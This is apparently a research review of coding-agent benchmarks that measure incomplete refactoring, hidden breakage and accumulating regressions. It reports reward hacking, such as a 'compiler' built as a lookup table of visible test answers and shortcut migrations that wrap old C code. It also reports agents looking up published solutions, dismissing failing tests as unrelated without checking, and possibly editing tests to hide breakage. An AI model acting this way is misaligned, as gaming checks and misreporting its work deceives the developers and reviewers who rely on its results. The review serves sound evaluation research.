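Shi and colleagues argue that the most common failure on SWE-Bench ProMax is incomplete refactoring. Agents often edit the central files correctly but miss call sites, configuration, documentation or test data that also need updating. The evidence is partly a count of edited files. In 90% of tasks, the reference patch changes about 20 files or fewer, while patches from both agents examined, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, change about 10 or fewer. For changes of up to about five files, the agents' file counts closely match the developers'.

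That gap suggests that agents miss some callers, but only indirectly. The comparison uses overall distributions, so it doesn't show which files an agent left out of a particular task or whether it edited the right ones. A smaller patch can also be complete. Suppose a developer renames `get_rate` and updates 20 files that call it. An agent could instead keep the old name as a one-line function that calls the new one, and edit a single file without breaking anything. Some omissions, such as failing to update documentation, don't affect behaviour.

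File counts can also miss damage. An agent may open the right file but edit it incorrectly, or the reference patch may leave out a caller that the developer overlooked.

*SWE Atlas* checks, for each run, whether the agent changed every file that the reference patch changes. Stronger models changed them all more often, but even the best one missed call sites on a meaningful share of tasks. An agent that kept the old function name would look incomplete by this measure even if every call site still worked.

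An agent can leave a change incomplete even when it has been told which files to edit. The most detailed instructions in RefactorBench name every file that needs editing, but in results from March 2025, GPT-4 solved only 27% of the tasks with these instructions. In about 44% of the checks that looked for a change, the agent had not edited the file. None of the agents tested solved a task that required changes to more than six files.

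The agent seems to have struggled partly because it lost track of its own work. Its harness, SWE-agent, showed the model only the five most recent results of its actions. When Gautam and colleagues added an up-to-date record of all the edits so far, the number of tasks solved rose by 43.9% on average. These models are far behind current ones, but the experiment shows that what is missing from an agent's view can include its own earlier edits. It also means that an agent may have found a caller that it left unedited.

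### Searching for leftover code

CodeTaste measures incomplete changes more directly, by searching the finished code for patterns that should have disappeared. In one task, a JavaScript project replaces a general function, `useStoreSelector`, with more specific ones such as `useSettingStore`. One rule, which Thillen and colleagues call reductive, matches any remaining call to the old function. Another, which they call additive, matches calls that fit the new pattern, whatever exact name the agent chose.

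An AI agent wrote the rules from the task description and the old code, without seeing the developer's solution. The software accepted a reductive rule only if it matched something in the old code and nothing in the developer's version. For an additive rule, it required the opposite. A language model then removed rules that enforced arbitrary choices, such as an exact class name. The average task has 63 reductive rules and 18 additive ones.

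An attempt's score combines the rules with the tests:

alignment = P × I

Here P is 1 if the attempt passes the tests and 0 otherwise, and I is the share of rules it satisfies. An attempt that satisfies 90% of the rules scores 0.9 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails them.

In the benchmark's Instructed Track, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring. The results below are from the version published at the ICML conference in 2026. The last column shows the average share of rules satisfied by the attempts that passed, which is the average alignment divided by the share of attempts that passed.

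| Model | Rules satisfied | Passed the tests | Alignment | Rules satisfied by passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76.0% | 69.6% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47.0% | 34.4% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43.0% | 32.1% | 75% |

Even when the tests passed, the agents left between 8% and 27% of the rules unsatisfied. Most rules are reductive, and a reductive rule fails if even one match remains anywhere in the codebase. This is good evidence that agents often stop before reaching every place that needs changing, and that the tests do not detect the omissions. It is weaker evidence of breakage, because unconverted code may still work. Some attempts also ran out of money. GPT-5.2 hit the $11-per-task limit 14 times.

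GPT-5.2 passed more often than Sonnet 4.5, even though it ran the tests less often. The agents' editing methods may explain part of the difference in test results. GPT-5.2 tended to make separate, targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands across many files at once. Such a command can update callers the agent has never read, but it can also change text that only looks like a caller.

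The Open Track gives the agent only a short hint, averaging 38 characters, about which part of the code needs improvement. The best alignment was 7.9%, by GPT-5.2. It rose to 15.1% when the model wrote a plan first, and to 20.6% when a judge that knew the developer's solution picked the closest of several plans. These low scores mainly show that agents choose different refactorings from the developers. One agent, for example, added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. That earns few points on this benchmark, but it may be less likely to break a caller than editing every import.

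Planning led three of the models to make changes two to three times as large. Some models then passed the tests much less often, by up to 23 percentage points, although GPT-5.2 did not. A team that asks an agent for a more ambitious refactoring should probably expect to do more checking.

### Tests combined with written criteria

In one SWE Atlas task, the agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's domain out of a web controller and into its own function. An attempt fails if a relevant test that used to pass now fails, if a new hidden test fails, or if the agent has edited any test file. Claude Opus 4.5 then checks the agent's changes against yes-or-no criteria, called rubrics, that experts wrote for the task. The criteria include whether the controller calls the new function, whether the agent removed four unused imports, and whether it changed the parameters of the deletion job.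 To resolve the task, the agent must pass the tests and meet every criterion except those about documentation.

On the June 2026 *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, models in the mini-SWE-agent harness passed all the tests on 65% to 75% of tasks. Weaker models met all the required criteria on under 35% of tasks, and the strongest met them on 55%. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 38.6% of the tasks in this harness in May 2026. If its test pass rate was between 65% and 75%, then between 26% and 36% of its attempts passed the tests but failed at least one required criterion.

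Most of that difference probably comes from unfinished or untidy work. Common failures include leaving the original code in place after copying it to a new module, forgetting to remove unused imports, and not connecting the new module to everything that should use it. Models rarely failed the criteria that penalise harmful changes, such as altering a function's parameters without updating all its callers. Some of the other failures could still be hidden breakage. For instance, agents sometimes merged two versions of a function and lost a feature that only one version had.

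A task from k6, a load-testing tool, shows how hidden tests and written criteria complement each other. The agent had to replace a two-step way of running a module with a single method that returns the stored result on later calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left the old ones in place, which the written criteria penalise. Its method also ran the module again on every call. A hidden test caught this in all three attempts by calling the method twice. Without that test, the error might have shown up only as repeated work or side effects.

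NITR shows that code can fail a structural check without being faulty. Of the 483 attempts made by 23 combinations of model and setup in March 2026, 64 (13.3%) passed the tests but failed a structural check. One task asks for an addition function that works with several types of number, and most models wrote a separate copy for each type. All the copies add correctly, and Zhu and colleagues object only that each new type will need another copy. The best NITR score, 57.1%, is hard to compare with scores on other benchmarks because NITR's agents could read files but not compile or run anything.

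The judge's reliability matters more than usual when an attempt has to meet every criterion. On a sample of 200 judgements, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed closely with human graders (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But if a task has 12 required criteria and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of satisfied ones, independently of each other, it will fail about 11% of perfect refactorings.

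### Recent scores and the link with searching

*SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) announced the refactoring leaderboard in May 2026. The scores below are from June and use each company's own harness.

| Model and harness | Tasks resolved, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 44.8% |
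| GPT-5.4, Codex | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 33.8% |

Each score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the order of the top five is uncertain. Newer models may do considerably better. On a 30-task sample, Claude Opus rose from under 20% to 45% in eight months.

Recent scores may also be inflated because the agents had internet access and the projects are public. In the original study, agents searched the projects' public files in only four of 210 attempts, and all four attempts failed. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, later changed the data for its companion benchmark on writing tests after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 began looking up the projects' own solutions. It is unclear whether Fable 5 did the same on the refactoring tasks.

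The leaderboard also reports that models that search and read more code tend to resolve more refactoring tasks. This compares different models, so it doesn't show that searching caused the success. A fairer test would use one model and vary only how much it could search.

The benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of searching by running some models in two harnesses. Across all three task types, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their own companies' harnesses as in mini-SWE-agent. Each also resolved about six percentage points more of the refactoring tasks in its own company's harness. However, the harnesses differ in other ways, so the comparison still doesn't isolate searching, and the six-point difference is within the margin of error.

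### Which hidden breakage could these benchmarks catch?

Suppose each benchmark included the change to `get_rate`, with the invoice job as the caller that the agent misses. The benchmarks that run the project's own tests would catch the skipped invoices only if one of those tests gave the job an unknown currency and checked what the job sent. SWE-Refactor would also have given the model a list of the function's callers, but a list drawn from the code's structure could easily omit the invoice job.

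The reviewers of SWE-Bench ProMax removed tests that checked behaviour beyond the scope of the refactoring, so that agents would not fail for ignoring unstated requirements. They might therefore discard a test of the nightly invoices as out of scope for a change to a currency lookup, even though it is the one test that would reveal the breakage. To measure hidden breakage, it would be better to keep any such test that passes on both the old program and the developer's version.

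CodeTaste runs far more tests than SWE Atlas, but its pass rule is looser. It runs the tests five times on the old code and five times on the developer's version, then records the lowest number of passes and the highest number of failures. The agent's version passes if it has at least that many passes and no more than that many failures. A newly broken test can therefore go unnoticed if another test that used to fail now passes. A project could also enter the benchmark with only 30% of its tests passing, and a test that already fails can't reveal new damage. The rules on code patterns would not help with the invoice job, because a search for calls to `get_rate` finds nothing there.

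A written criterion could catch the fault without a test. An expert who knew about the job could add "The nightly invoice job uses the default rate when the lookup raises an exception" to the SWE Atlas list. The criterion would have to name the job, because the judge receives only the task and the agent's changes, not the files the agent left unedited.

RefactorBench could similarly check the code's structure to confirm that the job catches the exception and then assigns the default rate. This check wouldn't need a database or stored invoices, but it could reject a correct solution with a different structure, and it would not detect a wrong default rate.

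Both approaches work only if the person writing the check knows about the invoice job. That is difficult in a real project with thousands of files, but much easier in codebases like NITR's, which the researchers wrote themselves and kept small. They could add a caller that a text search will not find and a hidden test that runs it, but the existing NITR tasks focus on design problems such as duplicated logic and unnecessary dependencies.

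## What do extra checks find after an agent's work passes the fixed tests?

Tests written in advance can cover only the situations their writers think of. After an agent finishes, other agents can search for a situation in which the new program behaves differently from the old one. In August 2026, Hong, Chi and colleagues tried this in *SWE Refactor Bench* on 88 pieces of work that had already passed every fixed check. These agents found a difference in 60 of them.

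The benchmark uses 20 open-source projects, which average 43,000 lines of code. In each task, an agent must move a whole project to a different technology while keeping its behaviour the same. Seven tasks change the programming language and seven change the framework, the library around which an application is organised. Three change the platform the program runs on, and three change the build system that turns source code into an installable product. One task is to rewrite cmark, a text converter, in Rust instead of C.

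Agents had 6 to 30 hours and no internet access. Eight models took part, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Some models ran at several levels of reasoning effort, which made 26 configurations in total. Each configuration attempted every task once, for a total of 520 runs.

### Why untouched code passes every behavioural test

Each fixed check compares the output of the agent's version in one situation with the output recorded from the original program. An agent that returns the original code unchanged therefore passes every check, and adding more checks of this kind would not help. Bug-fixing tasks avoid this problem because they include fail-to-pass tests, which the original code fails.

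The evaluation therefore starts with an audit of whether the migration happened. GPT-5.6 Sol reads both versions and answers five to ten questions per task, such as whether the build still compiles any C. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer counts. A run that fails even one question scores zero.

Thirty runs passed every recorded check but failed the audit. Some shortcuts of this kind are blatant, such as putting a thin Rust layer around the old C code. A more debatable case is a version of cmark by Claude Opus 5, which passed all 4,184 checks. The judge rejected it because the Rust copied the structure of the C, including its manual memory management. Such copying defeats much of the purpose of moving to Rust, but it may be less likely than a redesign to change behaviour.

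Two researchers from outside the project checked the audit on 156 runs and agreed with the model's judgment on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model's judgment was stricter. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a more mechanical alternative, which tests the structure of the code and keeps only tests that fail on the original repository and pass with the reference patch. This method would not work here because these migrations have no reference patch.

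### From 520 runs to 28

Runs that pass the audit must also pass every recorded check for their task. The tasks have 130,118 checks in all, from 113 to 21,769 each. Six agents then each have an hour to search for a difference.

| Stage | Runs entering | Runs stopped | Runs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the migration | 520 | 180 | 340 |
| Recorded checks | 340 | 252 | 88 |
| Search by six agents | 88 | 60 | 28 |

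Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58% passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, but only 26% passed them all. Some of the runs that narrowly failed would still have caused trouble. Four models rewrote a website and failed one check out of 21,769, because the home page stayed at `/` when it should have moved to `/#/`. According to Hong and colleagues, that difference breaks every existing bookmark and shared link.

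In the last stage, six searchers each receive the original codebase and the agent's version. Five have an assigned area, such as the installed files or the web addresses a server responds to, and the sixth can look anywhere. To reject a submission, a searcher must supply a test that passes on the original and fails on the agent's version, with the same result three times.

Requiring the test to pass on the original code is sensible because models often write faulty tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined model-written tests meant to close loopholes in coding tasks and found that most failed even on the known correct solution.

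The searchers broke 68% of the submissions that reached them. Successful searches took a median of 17 minutes, and unsuccessful ones ended after a median of 33 minutes. Many searchers therefore stopped well before their hour was up and might have found more if they had continued.

The 68% also depends heavily on a few tasks. Only 13 of the 20 tasks had any submissions that reached the search, and four of those tasks accounted for 61 of the 88 submissions that did.

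| Task | Submissions searched | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| File upload server, to a new web framework | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| PyCryptodome, to a new build system | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| QuickJS, to three processor architectures | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| Gson, to a new build system | 13 | 13 (100%) |
| Nine other tasks | 27 | 18 (67%) |

The upload server has only 803 lines, which may explain why its migrations passed the extra checks most often. All 13 Gson submissions failed, possibly because every model overlooked the same detail. With different tasks, the overall failure rate could easily have been much higher or lower.

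The benchmark's headline score understates hidden breakage, which is better measured by the number of submissions that survive all six searchers. A submission that passes the first two stages gets 40% of the marks, plus 10% for each searcher that fails to break it, so one with a proven fault can still score 90%. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, scored 47.0 out of 100, but only five of its 20 submissions survived all six searchers.

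### Two of the counterexamples

ChartMuseum is a server that stores software packages. The task was to replace its web framework, Gin, with another called chi. Users can upload a package either through a web form or as a raw file, and the server decides which it has received by reading a line of the request called the `Content-Type` header. For a form, the header normally looks like this:

```
multipart/form-data; boundary=abc
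```

The original program cuts the upload's `Content-Type` header at the first space or semicolon, which leaves `multipart/form-data`, and treats the upload as a form. The migrated program cuts only at the semicolon, which gives the same result unless there is a space before it. In that case, the migrated program keeps the space, fails to recognise the form, and sends the upload to the wrong handler.

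In the other example, agents had to translate go-yaml, a library that reads YAML configuration files, from the programming language Go to Zig. The original uses Go's standard function for reading times, which accepts a comma before fractions of a second, so it reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a time. The Zig version treats it as ordinary text, so a program that tried to calculate with that value could fail.

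In both cases, the agent needed a fact from outside the project's own code. The rule about spaces came from Gin, and the rule about commas came from Go's standard library. Whoever wrote the fixed checks for ChartMuseum did not know the rule about spaces either. These failures seem to come from a partial view of the code, but the results don't show whether the agents had read the relevant code and missed its importance.

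### How the result depends on the searcher

Two of the six searchers ran Claude Opus 5 and broke 55.7% and 53.4% of the submissions. The other four ran weaker models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and each broke between 21.6% and 26.1%.

| Searchers | Broken | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 60 of 88 (68%) | 28 |
| Without the two running Opus 5 | 42 of 88 (48%) | 46 |

Both rows cover the same submissions, with the same faults, so a rate of this kind is meaningful only with the list of searchers used. The rate will also tend to rise as models get better at finding faults. In February 2025, *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) found that leading models still struggled to construct inputs that exposed subtly wrong programs. To compare coding agents from different months, an evaluator must use the same searchers for all of them or run new searchers on the old submissions.

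Hong and colleagues conclude that the searcher's model matters far more than its instructions or effort setting, because the two Opus searchers had similar success despite differing in both. A single pair is thin evidence for this conclusion. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found in *PROBE* that the set-up mattered a great deal in a related task. They asked agents to find bugs in 20 repositories and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Agents that had to inspect a whole repository in one session found under 1% of those bugs. Giving each session a small group of files raised the share roughly tenfold. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort from low to its highest tested setting increased the share it found from 5.3% to 17.3%.

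Adding similar searchers may help less than expected. If the six searchers had succeeded independently at the rates above, all of them would have failed on only about six of the 88 submissions, instead of 28. This must be partly because some submissions are harder to break than others, and a few may contain no difference. But the searchers may also have overlooked the same things. Paina and colleagues found that different models reported similar types of bug, which differed from the types that maintainers fixed.

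A different search method can help when checks share blind spots. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) combined a coding agent with CrossHair, a tool that runs Python code on symbols instead of particular values and uses a solver to look for inputs that make it fail. On 11 web applications, CrossHair found 221 bugs that the researchers could reproduce. The same model reading the code without CrossHair found 1,824 bugs but missed a third of the ones CrossHair found. CrossHair mostly found crashes on unusual inputs such as empty strings, whereas reading mostly found wrong output. The skipped invoices in the billing system are closer to wrong output, since the job finishes without crashing.

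Opus 5 both wrote many of the submissions and searched for faults in them, so its searches could also have been biased. The Opus searchers broke 40.8% of the submissions by Opus and 65.0% of the others. Better submissions from Opus are a more likely explanation than favouritism, because the four other searchers also had less success with Opus's work, at 17.1% against 29.1%. Even so, the searchers broke 22 of the 38 Opus submissions that reached the search.

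### What does surviving the search prove?

A clean result shows only that six particular searchers found no difference in the time they spent. For random testing, *STADS* (2018) estimates the chance that the next input will reveal new behaviour, using a method ecologists use to estimate their chance of meeting a new species. If n random inputs produce f kinds of behaviour that appear exactly once, the chance that the next input produces a new kind is about f/n. When no input has exposed an error, f/n is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next one will.

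Suppose an evaluator runs the old and new invoice jobs on 10,000 random invoices and finds no difference, and five paths through the code were each taken by only one invoice. The chance that the next random invoice exposes a fault is then at most about 5/10,000, or 0.05%. This estimate covers only the kinds of input the generator produces, so it excludes faults that depend on an input the evaluator forgot, such as the job's `lookup` setting.

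No such figure is available for the 28 surviving migrations because the agent's inputs are not a random sample. The agent chooses each input based on what it has already read and tried, which is also why it can find a misplaced space that random inputs would probably never contain.

A proof that both versions behave alike would be stronger than any search. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents write a faster version of a function together with a computer-checked proof that it matches the original on every input. The method requires programs written in Lean, a language designed for proofs, and few real applications are written in it. For a migration from Go to Zig, someone would first have to describe both languages, and the libraries the program uses, in a form the proof can use.

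### Does every difference matter to a user?

Hong and colleagues treat every counterexample as decisive, however few users it would affect, because the new program is supposed to be a drop-in replacement. They do limit what counts as a counterexample. For cmark, searchers may not use differences in the internal layout of data or behaviour that the original also gets wrong.

*Testora* (2025) describes a pull-request checker with a narrower standard. The tool reports a difference only if a language model judges that it is noteworthy, occurs on every run, is reachable through the public interface with legal input, and goes against what the developer intended. The ChartMuseum fault meets most of these conditions, since HTTP allows a space before the semicolon. Whether it is noteworthy depends on whether any real client sends that space, which the server's operators could check in their logs.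 The comma is a weaker case because YAML's definition of a timestamp uses a full stop. Some configuration files may still rely on the comma, but probably very few do.

Other studies suggest that many of the differences and bugs that automated searches find matter little to developers. *DiffTestGen* (2026) examined 70 pull requests in which only its tool had found a change in behaviour, and identified five regressions. Most of the rest were changes that the developers wanted, which should be much rarer in a refactoring. In the bug-finding study, judges considered about 85% of the agents' findings to be real bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of those would remain unfixed for at least ten years. However, those bugs were already in the program, and users may have learned to live with them. Users are more likely to notice a regression.

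A study could reasonably report two rates, one for all confirmed differences and one for only those that real inputs trigger or that affect something on a list written before the run. The first is easier to reproduce, but the second is closer to what a reviewer wants to know.

### How far migrations resemble ordinary refactoring

Migrations and ordinary refactorings can both use the old program as the test oracle, but migrations can be much larger. Horikawa and colleagues counted an average of about eight refactoring operations per commit in Java commits where agents set out to refactor. A migration can involve rewriting tens of thousands of lines.

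An ordinary refactoring also keeps the same language and usually the same framework. An agent that tidies up ChartMuseum without replacing Gin can't lose Gin's rule about spaces. So the 68% is probably well above the rate for everyday refactoring.

The missing facts are likely to be in different places too. An agent that translates a whole project has to work through nearly all of its code, but it often lacks knowledge of the underlying libraries. The billing agent edited four functions and lacked a fact that was in another file of the same project. Build-system migrations are closer to the billing case because they leave most of the product's code unchanged. The searchers broke 28 of the 34 migrations that reached them, the highest share of any category, but the comparison for migrations covers the contents of the installed package as well as the program's behaviour.

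The method applies to ordinary refactoring better than the number does. An evaluator could give the searchers the old and new billing systems and ask them to find any invoice that differs between the two. The searchers would need a working copy of the invoice job with realistic settings, because they can only produce a counterexample for code they can run.

### Holding back tests that combine features

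Searching takes six agents up to an hour each per submission. A cheaper option is to write extra tests in advance and hide them from the agent. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 tasks in which agents build a program from a written specification. The smallest is a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Agents can see and run tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine those features, as real users would. The measure is

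gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In results from May 2026, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the gap between the two scores averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the software around the agent chose which draft to improve. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

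One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code, which worked on its own, could not find columns from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. Their most extreme case fits that definition. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, produced a C "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier draft in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software selected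 the table because its visible score was higher.

Such deliberate exploits were rare, though, and a gap between visible and hidden test results can have more ordinary causes. Tests that combine features are harder, so an imperfect program will usually do worse on them even if it contains no exploit. Some hidden tests also check things that the visible ones leave out. The researchers ran their C tests on a separate compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The difference arose mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs.

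Showing agents some combination tests reduced the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9 but increased it on the C compiler by 25 points.

These results are only indirect evidence about refactoring. The agents started from stub code and a full specification, so they had no working program to break and no existing callers to overlook. Their failures show that code can pass tests of its separate parts and still not work as a whole, but they do not measure how often an agent damages code it has not read.

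In a refactoring, the gap would be easier to interpret. If the evaluator keeps only tests that the old program passes, the gap starts at zero, and any hidden test that fails afterwards means the behaviour has changed. For the billing system, one visible test might look up an unknown currency and another might run the invoice job in dollars. A hidden test could combine them and run the invoice job with an unknown currency. Its author would not need to know how the job calls `get_rate`, but would still have to pick that combination, and 40 visible tests can form 780 pairs, many of which make no sense.

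## Does breakage accumulate over many changes, and what is known from real projects?

Once a reviewer accepts a change with hidden breakage, later changes build on it. Even if agents never get worse, faults add up. If each change independently breaks something with probability p, the chance of at least one regression in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each change independently has a 2% chance of causing hidden breakage, the chance of at least one break is 33% after 20 changes and 87% after 100. Earlier faults may also make later changes more likely to fail, and the damage would then grow faster.

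### Agents that keep changing the same code

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had agents work on the same code for up to 20 rounds. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims for a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each round, software runs the later version's tests on the current code. One agent, the architect, reads the failures and writes at most five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, edits the code to meet them. Neither agent may run or edit the tests.

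The zero-regression rate is the share of tasks that an agent gets through without ever breaking a passing test. In results from March 2026, it was below 25% for most models. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, exceeded 50%.

The zero-regression rate depends on how many rounds each task takes. A rate of 25% means a regression in about 7% of rounds if every task takes 20 rounds, and in about 13% if every task takes 10. Stronger models usually finished in fewer rounds, which gave them fewer chances to break anything.

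The set-up probably also raised the number of regressions, because the programmer can't run tests to catch its own mistakes. But the architect sees any broken test in the next round, and models may repair the damage, according to the dataset card for Skylenage's *SWE-CI*. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents break things, not how often the breakage stays hidden.

Chen and colleagues also found that regressions became more frequent but smaller over time. This pattern raises the change-level rate but may lower the test-level rate. Smaller regressions are easier to miss, because a change that breaks only one test would have looked safe without that test.

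### Results for later models

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, from November 2026, gives figures for newer models. Ten models worked through 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation, so the agent's only information about its earlier work was what it found in the code. The agent never received the results of the hidden tests.

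| Model | Chains with a regression | Chains that passed every hidden test at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.1% | 61.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.4% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.8% | 44.2% |

The middle column counts a chain if a passing test broke at any point, even if the agent later fixed the breakage. If every request carried the same risk, Opus 5.5 would cause a regression in about 1.3% of requests and Kimi K3 in about 2.8%. The three Opus models came out between May and September 2026, and each newer one broke tests in fewer chains. But the requests are for new behaviour, so the rates for refactoring could be quite different.

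### Do earlier faults cause later ones?

*SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a snowball effect, in which early errors spread through later work. On one project, Gemini 3 Flash did better when it started each task fresh than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did when they kept building on their own code. But a falling success rate over a sequence of tasks doesn't prove that earlier faults are responsible. The result of a later task reflects both its difficulty and the code it starts from, as *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) points out.

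BOBA separates the effect of undetected faults from the effect of how agents write code by giving agents the same request on different versions of the code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from code with an undetected fault than when they started from the developers' code. When they started from their own earlier work and it had passed the hidden tests, their results ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better than on the developers' code. Undetected faults therefore account for nearly all of the extra failures.

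These faults also tend to stay, as agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. They repaired more when told that the last request had failed, but not how. However, an extra round of repairs after each failed request also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Wang, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *FeatureArc* (October 2026). Ten agents each extended a feature over two to ten stages in a single session. They passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time if the previous stage had passed, and 22.6% if it had failed. Faults from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of later failures. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

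Most of these inherited faults were features that had never worked properly, rather than true regressions. In runs where the new behaviour had worked at every stage, later edits broke some of it 7.3% of the time. BOBA's figures are higher, at 23% to 43%, but length may explain much of the difference, because FeatureArc's tasks average only 3.6 stages. At the rates per request implied by BOBA, between 5% and 10% of sequences that short would contain a regression.

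FeatureArc also shows how an agent can see a regression and leave it in place. The agent's last test run failed in 367 stages. In 321 of them, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it, but it had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of them. For a refactoring, running that check takes little effort.

### How a test can lose its value and still pass

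A test may replace part of the program with a stand-in that returns a fixed answer. Suppose the billing system had a 41st test that ran the invoice job with a stand-in for `get_rate` that always returned `None`. The test checked that the customer received an invoice at the default rate. This was a sound test before the refactoring. Afterwards, the real `get_rate` raises an exception but the stand-in still returns `None`, so the test passes even though the real job skips the invoice.

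In *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find tests that need attention after a code change. Their benchmark, TEBench, has 314 tasks from 10 Java projects. In each task, the agent receives a project with a developer's code changes but the old tests. The agent must update the tests, and the researchers compare its choices with the developer's.

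The tests fall into three kinds. A breaking test fails on the new code. A stale test still passes, but the developer updated it because it did not check the new behaviour properly. A missing test is one the developer added. The results below, from May 2026, are averages over seven combinations of model and harness, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex CLI.

| Kind of test | Tasks that include it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
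|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 172 | 53% | 68% | 60% |
| Missing | 199 | 64% | 45% | 53% |
| Stale | 207 | 31% | 42% | 36% |

The agents found fewer than half of the stale tests, and over two thirds of the passing tests they changed were tests the developer had left alone. The seven combinations all scored between 45.7% and 49.4% overall, so a different model from the same period would probably not have helped. A simple program that flagged every test calling the changed code found 59% of the stale tests but produced over 39,000 false alarms.

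In one task, a change to the HTML library jsoup made some elements start on a new line. Several tests failed because they expected the old layout, and the agents that Shang and colleagues examined in detail corrected those tests. Another test, `unwrap`, removed all line breaks before comparing the output, so it passed with either layout. The developer rewrote it to check the layout too, but none of these agents did. The researchers explain that the agents looked for failures, fixed them and stopped, although they had been told that passing tests were not enough.

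The scores measure agreement with one developer's choices, and other choices could be just as good. The `unwrap` test, for instance, had never checked line breaks, so it checked as much after the change as before. But an agent that looks only at failing tests has no reason to open the invoice job's 41st test.

### Should the agent be allowed to edit tests?

In TEBench, the agents had to assume that the new code was right and change the tests to match it. Doing this is dangerous when the agent wrote the new code itself. Suppose the 41st test used the real `get_rate` and expected one invoice. It would fail after the refactoring, and the agent could make it pass by changing the expected number to zero. The reviewer would then see 41 passes, and the breakage would be hidden. The edited test would also fail if someone later repaired the invoice job.

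Forbidding agents to edit tests causes different errors. The requested change to `get_rate` necessarily breaks any old test that expects `None`. An agent that may not edit such a test must either leave it failing, which an evaluator may count as a regression, or distort the code to keep it passing. This problem is common when behaviour is supposed to change. More than half of TEBench's tasks include a test that failed for a legitimate reason. The share among all changes is lower, because the researchers chose commits in which developers had edited tests.

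SWE-CI avoids most of these conflicts by using tests from the later version of the project, which already match the intended behaviour, but those tests don't detect breakage in anything the developers have stopped testing. Another option is to let the agent edit the tests but also run the originals, and have someone decide whether the request called for the change in behaviour behind each original test that fails.

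### What happens to agents' changes in real projects

Users of a real project may run into faults that no benchmark tests for. Researchers have used public records to study what happens to agents' pull requests, but few have studied breakage found late. Horikawa and colleagues, for example, show what agents refactor but not which refactorings later caused breakage.

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied about 33,000 pull requests by five agents and closely read 600 that projects had not accepted to learn why. Rejected pull requests tended to be larger and failed the projects' automatic checks more often. These are mostly problems that somebody noticed before the code was merged, so the study provides little evidence about hidden breakage.

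Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) come closer in *Who Finishes the Job?* by following accepted pull requests to later fixes. Their data cover 6,774 pull requests by five agents and 5,044 by humans, all from popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. For each, they looked for a bug fix in the same project within the next 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. Two people and a language model then judged whether the fix corrected something the first pull request had introduced.

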